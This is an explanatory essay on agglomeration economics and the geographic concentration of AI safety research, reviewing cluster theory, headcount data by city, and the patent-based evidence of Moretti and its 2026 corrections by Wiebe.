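# Agglomeration Economics and the Concentration of AI Safety Research

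## What agglomeration economies are and where AI safety research is done

Agglomeration economies are gains in productivity that people or organizations get from being near others. Economists use them to explain why cities exist and why firms in the same trade locate in one expensive district when there is cheaper land nearby. A cluster is a group of people and organizations in one field and one region, such as film in Los Angeles or finance in London. Research fields also form clusters.

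AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their makers did not intend. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what goes on inside them (interpretability), or design safeguards. Other research concerns policy, law and institutions. Much of the technical work happens in the San Francisco Bay Area, where housing is expensive. Whether this concentration makes sense depends on what researchers there gain from one another, how hard it would be for the field to settle elsewhere, and how much one more researcher adds.

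### Marshall's account

The classic account comes from the English economist Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. Marshall noticed that an industry may start in a place for minor reasons. Sheffield made cutlery because it had good grit for grindstones, and other places gained industries because a royal court had attracted craftsmen or a ruler had invited foreign weavers to settle. Once there, an industry tends to stay for a long time, which Marshall attributed to the benefits people in the same skilled trade get from working near each other.

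Producers in such a district learn from one another. Marshall wrote that the mysteries of the trade are "in the air" there. Children pick them up without noticing, and when one man has a new idea, his neighbours soon add their own. Economists now call this a knowledge spillover, meaning useful knowledge that reaches people who neither produced it nor paid for it. Neighbouring producers can also support suppliers that none of them could support alone. A workshop that does one small step for dozens of producers, for example, can keep a costly machine running all day. The district also offers what Marshall called a constant market for skill, because employers and skilled workers each go where they can find the other.

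Marshall noted that isolation also has a social effect. If the owner of an isolated factory quarrels with his one skilled workman, the two have to keep working together because neither can easily replace the other. A researcher in a city with only one AI safety employer is in the workman's position, and may have to choose between a bad supervisor and moving to another city.

Marshall thought clustering had drawbacks. Central sites command high rents, and a district that depends on one industry suffers badly when demand for its product falls. For a research field that depends on grants and company budgets, the equivalent would be a large funder changing its mind about supporting the field.

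### Sharing, matching and learning

Economists today mostly use a different list: sharing, matching and learning. It comes from Duranton and Puga's *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (2003), the draft of a handbook chapter published in 2004. They objected that the usual reading of Marshall lists what passes between neighbours (workers, suppliers and ideas) without explaining why being close helps. A model in which a bigger market produces better matches works the same way whether it matches workers, components or ideas, so they classified by mechanism instead.

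Their simplest example of sharing is an ice rink. A thousand people can share one rink, but nobody can build a thousandth of a rink for private use. Researchers share facilities too. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, an undated LessWrong forum post, names Constellation, Mox and LISA as shared offices and says such places can house new organizations, independent researchers and remote staff, and host workshops and seminars. A seminar costs about as much to organize for ten people as for forty.

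Compute, the processing power that researchers need to train and run models, is a less convincing example because people anywhere can rent it over the internet. It becomes a local advantage only when a sponsor ties access to a place. An example is the Foresight Institute's plan for two sites in San Francisco and Berlin. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, they were to open in April 2026 and provide grants, office space and compute, on condition that projects take an active part in the local community.

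Sharing also covers Marshall's suppliers. In Duranton and Puga's model, producers do better when they can choose from a wider range of specialized inputs, and each specialist needs enough customers to cover its fixed costs. A larger industry therefore supports more specialists. Total output is Y = L^(1+ε), where L is the local workforce and ε is a positive number that is larger when one specialist is harder to replace with another. Output per worker is therefore L^ε, so it is about ε percent higher when the workforce is 1% larger. For researchers, ε is the cluster-size elasticity, the percentage change in a researcher's output that goes with a 1% change in the size of the local cluster. If it were 0.1, doubling the cluster would raise output per head by about 7%. Economists have to estimate the elasticity from data because the theory doesn't determine its value.

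To model matching, Duranton and Puga place all possible skills on a circle with a circumference of 1. Workers' skills and employers' requirements are both spread evenly around it. A worker whose skill is at distance z from what the employer needs bears a cost of μz, which can be thought of as retraining. With n employers, the average distance is 1/(4n), so the average mismatch cost is μ/(4n).

Each employer also has a fixed cost α before it produces anything, and new employers enter until profits reach zero. That happens at n = √(μL/α). Four times as many workers bring only twice as many employers, because employers in a crowded market have to bid against one another for staff. Each employer ends up larger and spreads its fixed cost over more people. Average income per worker is then

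β − (5/4)√(αμ/L),

where β is what a worker produces before anyone subtracts these costs. Four fifths of the amount subtracted is fixed cost and one fifth is mismatch. Both shrink as the workforce grows, but ever more slowly: each doubling removes about 29% of whatever loss remains. A cluster that grows from 50 people to 100 gains far more per head than one that grows from 1,000 to 1,050.

The part of this argument about bidding for staff applies only loosely to AI safety, because many of the field's employers are nonprofits that do not set wages to maximize profit. The part about mismatch does apply, because it requires only that skills and jobs vary, as they do in this field. Someone who is good at studying the internals of models is not necessarily good at writing tests for dangerous capabilities, and is more likely to end up in the wrong job in a town with three employers than in one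 with thirty.

*Location Discussion Takeaways*, a post about whether a group of organizations should leave the Bay Area, gives first-hand examples of matching for jobs and for co-founders. The organizations belonged to the rationalist and effective altruism communities, two overlapping movements with a strong interest in AI risk. The post's author and a colleague, Habryka, had each worked for four of them, which the author thought was possible only because the area had a critical mass of like-minded people. Habryka also thought it very unlikely that he would have started the new version of LessWrong without knowing one particular person socially. These are the recollections of people who had stayed, and nobody collects stories of projects that failed to start in Berkeley. A hub is a city or region with enough AI safety organizations that a researcher can change jobs without moving.

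A choice of employers also affects training. If only one employer in town can use a certain skill, it can offer the lowest wage the worker will accept, and a worker who expects this will not bother to acquire the skill. If there are two such employers, they have to compete for the worker, which raises the wage and makes the skill worth acquiring. Narrow research techniques look like skills of this kind. Duranton and Puga add that competition for staff can have the opposite effect when the employer makes the investment, because it lowers the employer's return. An AI safety organization whose senior people train juniors therefore has some reason to give them less time for it when a dozen other employers are nearby.

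Most researchers who praise a place probably have learning in mind. Much of their skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by working with or talking to those who have it. Examples are knowing when to abandon an experiment and recognizing when a surprising result is just a bug. Duranton and Puga model this kind of learning with two generations. The young start out unskilled and live either in a city or alone in the countryside. They can become skilled only through face-to-face contact with skilled workers. Their chances rise with the number of skilled workers in the city, though each additional one adds less. Living in the city costs everyone more, and only some of the young there become skilled, so moving there is a gamble. A graduate who pays Berkeley rent for a few months hoping to find a mentor is taking the same gamble.

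The model states the idea clearly but is not evidence for it, because it assumes that skill passes only in person, which is the point in dispute. Because the pupil pays the teacher half of what the skill is worth, the knowledge passed on is not strictly a spillover. Puga (2009) acknowledged in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies* that economists had good models of sharing and matching but did not understand learning in cities deeply enough.

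### Gains from one's own field and gains from a big city

An AI safety researcher in London is near others in the field, as well as civil servants, statisticians, journalists and software firms. Economists distinguish between the gains from being near people in one's own field and the gains from a city's size and variety. Marshall noticed both, and thought that some manufacturing towns kept growing because they combined a specialized trade with varied employment. The writer Jane Jacobs made the stronger claim, in a 1969 book, that new ideas come from variety.

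Duranton and Puga built a model in which varied cities act as nurseries for young firms, while specialized cities suit firms that have found their production process. A young firm does not yet know which of several processes suits it, and it can only try out processes that other firms in the same city already use. In a varied city it can try many of them without moving, but firms in other sectors crowd the city without supporting any suppliers that it could share. Once it has found the right process, it no longer benefits from variety, and it moves to a specialized city if moving is cheap enough.

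Taken at face value, the model suggests that a field still unsure of its methods belongs somewhere varied. AI safety seems to qualify, since its researchers still disagree about which lines of work matter. But the candidate locations are not purely specialized or purely varied. The Bay Area has the safety organizations as well as two great universities and the AI industry. If researchers there do better work, it is hard to tell whether that comes from being near other safety researchers or from being near the universities and AI companies. The answer matters a good deal to anyone thinking of starting a cluster in a cheaper town, because fifty safety researchers could move there together but would no longer be near Stanford. For people who work on policy, the useful neighbours may be officials rather than researchers, which is a reason to be in Washington or Brussels even if few colleagues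 are there.

### Cluster effects and sorting

Suppose that researchers in Berkeley produce twice as much as researchers elsewhere. Working in Berkeley may make people more productive, or employers there may hire the strongest applicants from everywhere, who would have done just as well in Leeds. The second explanation is called sorting, the tendency of already productive people to move to large clusters. Comparing the same person's output before and after a move separates the two explanations, because output changes only if the cluster has an effect.

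Duranton and Puga describe a model that gives good reason to expect skilled workers to sort into expensive cities. Each worker teams up at random with someone local, and the pair split what they produce. Skilled workers gain the most from skilled partners. If the city is expensive enough, less skilled workers stay away, because their half of the gain from a better partner does not cover the extra cost of living there. Skilled workers do produce more once they have found each other, but this gain depends on who is in the city and would not last if workers of all skill levels moved in.

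Real filters are cruder than that. *There should be more AI safety hubs* points out that mid-career professionals often cannot move to the Bay Area the way students and recent graduates can, however convinced they are that the work matters. A cluster that draws people who can move easily will look young and unattached, and perhaps unusually committed, before it has affected anyone.

People sometimes move for reasons unrelated to work. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates AI models, gives family reasons for returning to the Bay Area, where the same person plans to start a nonprofit for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend). Such moves are useful to economists because a change in output after the move is less likely to have been the reason for it, but economists need a great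 many of them. The reliability of any estimate of the cluster effect depends on how well it accounts for sorting.

### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed recent headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people at half time count as one), with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He searched for organizations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. For the broader institutes, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

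Several readers pointed out under the post that it counts only people at AI safety organizations, which is narrower than the field. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where McAleese had counted 10 people, put the true number at about 18. The same reader noted that the count left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety but don't belong to anything with safety in its name. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought the count there was too high, since perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed did relevant work. Overall, the total is more likely too low than too high. No later headcount of similar detail seems to have appeared. In March 2026, the columnist Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic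 flight, but this was a rough estimate meant to alarm readers.

### Where they are

There appears to be no reliable census of AI safety researchers by location. *There should be more AI safety hubs* places most of the talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, but gives no figures. McAleese's list allows a rough check for technical researchers. These are its ten largest active organizations, with their main locations added.

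| Organization | Full-time equivalents (McAleese) | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | London |
| Anthropic | 40 | San Francisco |
| METR | 31 | Berkeley |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | London |
| Apart Research | 30 | Mostly remote |
| Goodfire | 29 | San Francisco |
| MATS | 20 | Berkeley |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | Stanford |
| Apollo Research | 19 | London |
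| Constellation | 18 | Berkeley |

The ten organizations have 287 people, a little under half of the technical total. Of these, 158 (55%) belong to organizations based in the Bay Area and 99 (34%) to those based in London. These shares are approximate because the headcounts are estimates, Google DeepMind also has safety staff in California, and MATS (a research training programme) also runs in London. Counting all 30 of DeepMind's safety staff as Californian would raise the Bay Area's share to about two thirds.

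On the policy side, by contrast, the four largest entries in McAleese's list are all in Europe: the European AI Office in Brussels, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Leverhulme Centre, and the governance staff of the UK AI Security Institute. A 2026 article in the journal Nature about Britain's growing influence was headlined *A global capital for AI safety is emerging*, with the addition that it was not in Silicon Valley.

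Job advertisements also point to the Bay Area. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, an undated and probably old discussion, includes a count of the AI safety and policy vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of the 112 vacancies, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. A larger analysis of the same board, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, covers 540 organizations from March 2023 to March 2026 but has no breakdown by city. Anthropic accounts for 253 of those postings and the UK AI Security Institute for 215.

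All of these sources start from organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations or that a specialist job board lists as such. The field looks far less Californian when measured by published papers. ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026. A language model classified 999 of these as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts, and the full text of 954 was available. Only 150 of the 954, about 16%, listed a known AI safety organization or funder in their affiliations or acknowledgments. The true figure is somewhat higher, since the check relied on a fixed list of names and missed perhaps one affiliation in ten. Even so, most of the researchers who wrote these papers work outside the group that McAleese counted.

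Some of the other 804 may still work in the Bay Area, since a Berkeley professor with no tie to any listed organization would be among them. Conference papers also leave out much of the specialist organizations' work, which often appears in reports and blog posts. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted by the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences since 2019 are about control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Yet control is the main focus of Redwood Research in Berkeley.

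The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which defines AI safety broadly, has better evidence on location. ETO's *AI safety* ranks organizations by how many English-language safety articles their researchers wrote or co-wrote from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh ranks first with 646, followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (452) and Stanford (445). Of these five, only Stanford is in the Bay Area. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds that 30% of safety articles have American authors, 18% have European authors and 12% have Chinese authors. The American share rises to 44% among the most cited tenth of articles. ETO calls its country figures fuzzy estimates because many articles lack affiliation data and the dataset omits work published only in Chinese.

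The Bay Area has perhaps half of the people at specialist technical organizations, but a much smaller share of the people who publish on AI safety. People who call AI safety a Bay Area field are usually thinking of those at the specialist organizations.

### The AI industry

The companies whose models safety researchers study are at least as concentrated. *AI Engineering* (2026), a job board's snapshot of its own listings on 27 April 2026, has 2,377 AI and machine-learning vacancies in the Bay Area, or 48% of the 4,931 listings worldwide with a recognizable location. New York had 10% and London under 6%. Another 1,519 listings had no recognizable location, but even if none of them were in the Bay Area, its share would be 37%. The board collects vacancies from some 560 hiring systems, and a different selection of employers could give quite different numbers. Brookings' *New data shows that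 without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* put the Bay Area at nearly a quarter of American generative AI postings in the year to July 2023. The Bay Area's share of American listings on the 2026 board is 71%. Some of that difference may be real growth, but most of it probably comes from which employers were in each sample.

AI investment seems to be more concentrated than AI research. According to AI World's *Mapping the US AI ecosystem* (2026), San Francisco received around 70% of American AI investment in 2025, while Boston led in research output with 704 papers and San Francisco came fifth with 434. AI World does not say where these figures come from. Its ranking also counts San Francisco separately from San Jose, another Bay Area city, which has 562 papers. Combined, the two would come first.

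AI safety differs most clearly from the wider AI industry in its concentration in London. The city has about a third of the staff at the ten largest technical safety organizations, but about one in twenty of the AI vacancies on the 2026 board. Most of those safety staff work for two employers, a government institute founded in 2023 and a company that Google bought in 2014.

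## Whether larger clusters make researchers more productive

Patents are a convenient way to estimate the cluster-size elasticity. Each one carries a date and its inventors' home addresses, so economists can see who worked near whom and how much each of them produced. The usual argument from patents goes like this:

1. Inventors in larger clusters patent more.
2. This is not just because productive inventors move to large clusters.
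3. Nor is it because something else about those places, such as a local subsidy, both attracts inventors and helps them patent more.
4. So larger clusters make inventors more productive.

Patent records show that inventors in larger clusters patent more. Ruling out sorting and other local causes is much harder, and the best-known attempt ran into serious problems in 2026. The argument that larger clusters make researchers more productive also depends on more patents meaning more useful work.

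### Moretti's estimate

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), published in the American Economic Review, uses American patents from 1971 to 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors, the top 10% by number of patents over the whole period. In the working paper behind the article, Moretti (2019) defines a cluster as one of five broad research fields in one of 179 city regions. He measures a cluster's size by its share of all inventors in that field nationwide. When several inventors share a patent, he credits each with an equal fraction of it.

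Moretti then relates the logarithm of an inventor's patents in a year to the logarithm of the size of the local cluster. He compares each inventor's output across years, which removes lasting differences in talent. He also removes lasting differences between employers and anything that affects every field in a city in a given year, such as a new airport or a rise in rents. The estimate therefore comes mainly from inventors who moved and from clusters that grew or shrank relative to other fields in the same city.

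His main estimate of the elasticity is 0.0676, with a standard error of 0.0139. Since 2^0.0676 is about 1.048, doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 4.8% more patents per inventor. Many American clusters differ in size by far more than a factor of two. In 2007 the Bay Area had 867 times as many computer science inventors as Gainesville, Florida, the median cluster in that field, and 867^0.0676 is about 1.58. If the elasticity is causal and holds over the whole range, the same inventor would patent about 58% more in the Bay Area than in Gainesville.

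The elasticity implies little difference in productivity between two established hubs. Among the ten largest technical AI safety organizations, those based in the Bay Area have about 1.6 times as many staff as those in London. If the same elasticity applied to them, the Bay Area's larger size would make output per researcher about 3% higher there than in London.

The estimate is within the usual range for this kind of research. Moretti cites a review of 34 studies of agglomeration, and his figure is below the middle of their range. Two studies of France imply elasticities of about 0.03, while one of American manufacturing found 0.2. The studies define output and measure the size of a place differently, so they support one another only loosely. Still, economists had reasons to believe in agglomeration economies before Moretti's article appeared.

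### His tests for sorting and local causes

When Moretti compared each inventor with themselves at different times, rather than with other inventors, the elasticity rose from 0.068 to 0.092, which surprised him. The rise counts against the simplest kind of sorting, because the elasticity would have fallen if large clusters were full of people who patent a lot wherever they live.

A rise in a researcher's patents after a move to a larger cluster doesn't rule out sorting, because employers may pick people who are about to do well. Suppose a company in San Jose hires a promising engineer from Gainesville a year before her best work. She will patent more after the move, but she would have done so in Gainesville too.

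If the inventors who move are rising stars, they should already be improving before they leave. Moretti checked this by tracking inventors for five years before and after they moved. He found no clear improvement beforehand, an immediate rise in productivity when they moved, and most of the gain still there five years later. A newcomer has little time to learn anything in the year of the move, but Moretti responds that he dates patents by when the inventor applied, and that research projects in software and electronics often take less than a year.

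Other local causes need a different test. If a county subsidizes biotech, for example, the subsidy attracts inventors and enlarges the cluster, but it also pays for better equipment, and inventors may patent more because of the equipment. To get around this, Moretti used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the size of the cluster but affects patents in no other way. His instrument was the growth of local companies' research in other cities. Microsoft, for example, had three computer science inventors in Boston in 1996. When it expanded its research elsewhere, it was likely to expand in Boston too, which gave inventors at other Boston companies more neighbours for reasons unrelated to Boston. Using only growth of this kind, Moretti obtained elasticities between 0.042 and 0.063, close to his main estimate.

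### Rochester after Kodak

Moretti also used a natural experiment, the decline of Kodak. The camera-film company had its headquarters in Rochester, New York, and employed about half of the city's inventors in 1996. Demand for film collapsed as digital cameras replaced it, and the number of Kodak inventors in Rochester fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. Because a worldwide change in technology caused the decline, the city's other inventors lost many of their neighbours for reasons unrelated to their own work.

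Moretti excluded Kodak's inventors and everyone who patented in photography, then followed people who had patents in both 1996 and 2007, wherever they lived in 2007. Output per person fell by about 0.205 in logs in the rest of the country, and by a further 0.206 (about 19%) for those who had been in Rochester in 1996.

An elasticity of 0.0676 is far too small to account for the fall of 0.206. Moretti reports that the Rochester cluster shrank by 49.2% relative to other cities. That figure is almost certainly a log change, which would make the cluster about 39% smaller, since his regression for the log of cluster size gives −0.491 and he reads similar coefficients as percentages. At an elasticity of 0.0676, the remaining inventors should have lost about 3.3% of their output. A fall of 0.206 requires an elasticity of 0.206/0.491, or about 0.42, six times the main estimate. Even if 49.2% were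 an ordinary percentage, the expected loss would be only 4.5% and the implied elasticity 0.30.

Moretti's own elasticities for Rochester are lower, between 0.13 and 0.25, though even 0.13 is nearly twice the national figure. He compared all the non-Kodak inventors active in 1996 with all those active in 2007, instead of following the same people, and found a relative decline in Rochester of only 6% to 9%. He suggests, plausibly, that other local employers hired some of Kodak's best inventors, which raised the average and hid part of the decline.

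Losing established neighbours suddenly may do more harm than gaining new ones gradually does good. But Kodak's collapse could also have hurt the city's inventors in ways unrelated to the size of the cluster. Local suppliers lost a major customer, and house prices and tax revenue may have fallen. Xerox, another important employer of inventors in Rochester, had its own troubles in the same years.

Moretti checked some of these possibilities. When he compared all the inventors active in each year, leaving out Xerox's inventors made little difference. He also left out industries that sell to makers of photographic equipment. With his full set of controls, the decline among the people he followed then grew from 0.309 to 0.459, while the decline among all active inventors shrank from 0.092 to 0.063. Lost sales to Kodak therefore don't explain the fall among the people he followed. But an estimate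 that changes this much when some industries are left out probably depends on rather few inventors.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from one city, Rochester, where a few companies did much of the patenting. The largest that Moretti lists for 1996 are Corning, with 99 patents, and Bausch & Lomb, with 42. Corning was a major producer of optical fibre and lost heavily when the telecoms boom ended in 2001. If a company like that cut its research for reasons unrelated to Kodak, the cut would look like an effect of Kodak's decline. Moretti would need several cities like Rochester to tell the two apart.

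### Wiebe's corrections

Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Investors* (a mistake for "Inventors"), checked Moretti's code and found errors in both the test of movers and the instrumental variable. The American Economic Review, which published Moretti's article, accepted Wiebe's comment. *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers*, a March 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, praised the journal for accepting it and noted that this almost never happens.

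Moretti's test of inventors who moved between clusters contained a coding error. To estimate the effect in the year of the move, his code should have used the change in cluster size that came from moving, and only for that year. It instead used the current size of the inventor's cluster in every year, so the jump he found does not show how moving affects patenting. When Wiebe used the difference in size between each mover's old and new clusters, he found no effect on patents.

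Moretti calculated his instrumental variable incorrectly because his data were in the wrong order. He needed the yearly change in the number of inventors that companies employed outside a given city. His code computed this by subtracting each row of data from the next, which works only if each city's rows are together. They weren't, so the code subtracted one city's figures from another's. When Wiebe sorted the rows correctly, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

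The correlation remains. In a supplemental appendix, Wiebe explains that Moretti's code matched some inventors to companies partly at random, so it produced a slightly different dataset each time it ran. With a fixed matching rule, Wiebe gets an elasticity of 0.0588 instead of 0.0676, so doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 4.2% higher productivity. But without the two tests, nobody can tell from these data how much of the correlation comes from sorting or from other local causes.

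Wiebe's null results don't show that clusters have no effect either. He points out that the data may record moves wrongly, which would hide a real effect, because counting people who never moved as movers pulls the average effect towards zero. The appendix describes problems that could easily create false moves. Patents from Fremont, in the Bay Area, appear under three different regional codes, so an inventor who stayed in Fremont might seem to have changed region. The code also deletes "Jr." and "Sr." from names, so a father and son can become one person with two addresses. The elasticity that Moretti reported is also small, so a test has to be very precise to distinguish it from zero.

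Moretti does not seem to have published a reply. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe writes that he emailed Moretti about the test of movers in July 2023 and never got an answer, although Moretti later refereed the comment for the journal and gave useful feedback. Wiebe had begun working on Moretti's article because Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, hired him to extend it. According to him, the article was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing grants.

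Wiebe advises readers "don't update too much on this paper," which seems right. The corrected tests are weak evidence against a cluster effect, since they could have detected one and did not, but someone who believed in agglomeration economies for other reasons need not change their mind. None of the ten problems Wiebe lists is specific to the Rochester comparison, though it uses the same patent data. Rochester is therefore the main causal evidence left in Moretti's article, but it is a single case, and the effect there is larger than his own elasticity implies.

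### Better patents or just more of them

Moretti had also found that inventors in larger clusters produce better patents, judging by how often later patents cite them. He estimated an elasticity of 0.093 for citations per patent. If that were right, counting patents would understate the benefit of a large cluster.

Wiebe found that this result came mostly from the way Moretti handled uncited patents. Zero has no logarithm, so Moretti's code added 0.00001 to each citation count before taking logs. This gives an uncited patent a value of about −11.5, a patent with one citation about 0, and a patent with ten about 2.3. The difference between zero citations and one therefore counts five times as much as the difference between one and ten. Inventors in larger clusters are slightly more likely to have at least one citation in a given year, and the added constant turned this slight advantage into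 a large positive effect.

Wiebe corrects how Moretti divided citations among co-authors and uses a method that needs no added constant. He gets an elasticity of −0.077, meaning that patents from larger clusters get fewer citations on average. He suggests that companies in big clusters may file more patents for use in lawsuits, which would raise the number of patents without adding much to knowledge. Another measure of a patent's importance, which compares its text with earlier and later patents, also gives a negative estimate, but it is indistinguishable from zero with the full set of controls.

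The reversal weakens the correlation between cluster size and output but doesn't eliminate it. When Wiebe weights each patent by its citations, the elasticity is 0.08, about a third lower than the 0.12 for unweighted patents under the same method. The cause of the remaining correlation is just as uncertain.

### Which clusters and which inventors

Moretti reported that the elasticity was similar in small and large clusters. He divided clusters into four groups by size and estimated an elasticity for each, but his code forced all four groups to have the same baseline level of patenting. Wiebe let the baselines differ and ran the estimates twice, once ranking clusters within each field and year, as Moretti had, and once ranking them across all fields and years together.

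| Clusters by size | Moretti | Wiebe, ranked within field and year | Wiebe, all ranked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0.070 | 0.019 | −0.007 |
| Second quarter | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0.073 |
| Third quarter | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.175 |
| Largest quarter | 0.082 | 0.143 | 0.219 |

Doubling one of the smallest clusters in Moretti's ranking is associated with about 1.3% more patents per inventor, while doubling one of the largest is associated with about 10% more. If these figures are causal, a very small group of researchers gains little from adding a few more, and breaking up a large group substantially reduces its members' productivity. But like the main estimate, they are correlations, and sorting could produce the same pattern if the largest clusters are the best at recruiting people whose productivity is already rising.

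The correlation is also confined to prolific inventors. When Moretti included all inventors instead of the top tenth, the elasticity fell to 0.018, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The elasticity was 0.10 for the top 5% and 0.25 for the top 1%. Wiebe calculated an elasticity of −0.035 for the bottom 90%, which means that doubling the cluster size is associated with about 2% fewer patents per inventor in that group. He thinks larger clusters may crowd out less productive inventors.

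One interpretation is that strong researchers learn from the others in a large cluster, while everyone else competes with them. But Moretti classifies inventors by the patents they filed over the whole period, so if working in a large cluster helps people patent, some inventors are in the top group because of their cluster. A young researcher cannot tell from the figures which group she would join, so they are a poor basis for deciding who should move.

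Moretti regards his elasticity estimate of 0.0676 as a lower bound because he observes inventors only in years when they patent, so someone who moves to a small cluster and stops inventing drops out of the data. In support, he shows that the elasticity grows with the period over which he counts patents, from −0.025 by month to 0.068 by year and 0.171 over three years.

Wiebe objects that this cannot be the reason, because people with no patents are missing whichever period Moretti chooses. Wiebe attributes the pattern to co-authors. When Moretti's measure is applied to a single month, an inventor's co-authors make up much of the local cluster, and each co-author also reduces the inventor's share of the patent. The arithmetic alone then links larger clusters to less output per person. Under either explanation, the size of the estimate depends heavily on using a year as the unit, and nothing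 in the argument requires a year.

### Inventors who moved because of taxes

Moretti compares large clusters with small ones, which would understate the benefit of a large cluster if some of it reaches people elsewhere. The working paper *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* provides some evidence that it does, reporting that a larger cluster raises the output of local inventors and of inventors in other cities whose employer has staff in the cluster.

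Murata and Nakajima take a different approach from Moretti's in *Marshall meets Bartik*, an April 2026 preprint. They study how a top inventor's arrival affects the inventors already in a place. Top inventors are drawn to regions that are already doing well, so comparing places that attract them with places that don't would be misleading. Murata and Nakajima therefore look for arrivals caused by state income taxes.

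They first estimate how differences in tax rates affect the chance that a top inventor moves from one commuting zone to another. (A commuting zone is a group of counties that form one local labour market.) They then use these chances to predict how many top inventors each zone should receive from all the others in a given year. If New Jersey raises its tax on high earners, for example, some of its inventors might leave for California. Finally, they test whether local inventors patent more when the predicted number of arrivals is higher. This works as long as taxes in New Jersey affect patents in California only by sending inventors there.

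In data covering 716 commuting zones from 1977 to 2009, top inventors (the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years) moved 9,178 times. Murata and Nakajima find that each additional arrival of a top inventor raises the patents of local inventors by about 6%. The gain is 4% for local inventors who share neither an employer nor a patent with the newcomers. This second figure is more interesting because a newcomer's colleagues could benefit without any spillover to the rest of the region. A gain among inventors with no formal link to the newcomer is close to what Marshall meant by knowledge in the air, though it does not show how the knowledge passes between them.

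Murata and Nakajima's method may not isolate the effect of top inventors, because a tax increase that drives them out may also drive out investors, executives and less prolific inventors. If these people go to the same places, the estimated effect of top inventors will include whatever the others contribute. Murata and Nakajima also measure the total patents of a zone's local inventors, whereas Moretti measures patents per inventor. The total can rise because each person produces more or because more people are inventing. Finally, the paper is a preprint, so other economists have had little time to check it, and Moretti's errors went uncorrected for years even after publication in a leading journal.

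Even if the 6% figure is right, it cannot be compounded over every arrival in a region the size of the Bay Area. The average commuting zone receives 0.39 top inventors a year, so arrivals are rare in most places. The zone around San Jose received 724 over the 33 years, or about 22 a year, and the zone that includes San Francisco and Oakland received 557, or about 17 a year. If each of 22 arrivals raised local patents by 6%, the San Jose zone would produce more than three times as many patents as in a year without arrivals.

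The implied number of extra patents in San Jose is just as implausible. Local inventors in the average zone file about 86 patents a year, so a 6% gain is about five extra patents. In the San Jose zone they file more than 4,300 a year, so the same gain is 260. One prolific newcomer might lead to five more patents among the neighbours, but hardly 260. The percentage gain from each arrival must be much smaller where there are already many top inventors, but we can't tell how much smaller from an average over 716 mostly small places.

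## How far knowledge travels and when meeting in person matters

Murata and Nakajima distinguish "knowledge in the lab", which a newcomer shares with colleagues and co-inventors, from "knowledge in the air", which reaches other inventors in the region. If knowledge in the air exists, how close together researchers need to be depends on how it reaches strangers.

Not everything that people learn from one another is a spillover. What a company learns by buying a licence is not, because the company pays for it. Coauthors produce a paper jointly, so what they learn from each other is a spillover only if it also helps with their other work.

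Spillovers can explain clusters only if knowledge gets harder to obtain with distance from its source. If an idea from Berkeley reached everyone in the world equally well, nobody would need to live in Berkeley to use it.

### Written and tacit knowledge

Anyone with an internet connection can get written knowledge, such as papers, patents and published code, within seconds. Sharing tacit knowledge takes up the time of the person who has it. A researcher can send a paper to a thousand people as easily as to one, but can sit beside only one or two of them while they debug an experiment.

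New techniques are often the most tacit, because nobody has yet worked out which details matter. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), a study of life scientists, cites earlier work suggesting that techniques often stay partly tacit long after their discovery and pass from person to person within close research teams.

A lot of knowledge could be written down but isn't, such as the results of failed experiments. A researcher could report in one sentence that a method stopped working on a larger model, but would get little credit for doing so. This isn't strictly tacit knowledge, but it spreads in much the same way, since people nearby hear about the failure and everyone else repeats the experiment. Publishing more of these results would spread them through the field, though it wouldn't pass on skills that people learn by watching.

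### Tracing knowledge through patent citations

The economist Paul Krugman once objected that knowledge flows leave no paper trail. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, replied that they sometimes do, because patents cite earlier patents. Their method works like this:

1. Take a set of older patents and find the later patents that cite them.
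2. Set aside citations that companies make to their own patents, which are not spillovers.
3. For each remaining citing patent, find a control: a patent from about the same date and in the same technology class that does not cite the older patent.
4. Compare how often the citing patents and the controls come from the same place as the older patent.

The controls are needed because industries cluster. Many citations to a Silicon Valley chip patent will come from Silicon Valley because chip companies are there. If 10% of the citing patents come from the same city as the patent they cite, and 4% of the controls also come from that city, the industry's location alone would explain the 4%. Only the other six percentage points count as evidence that knowledge stays local.

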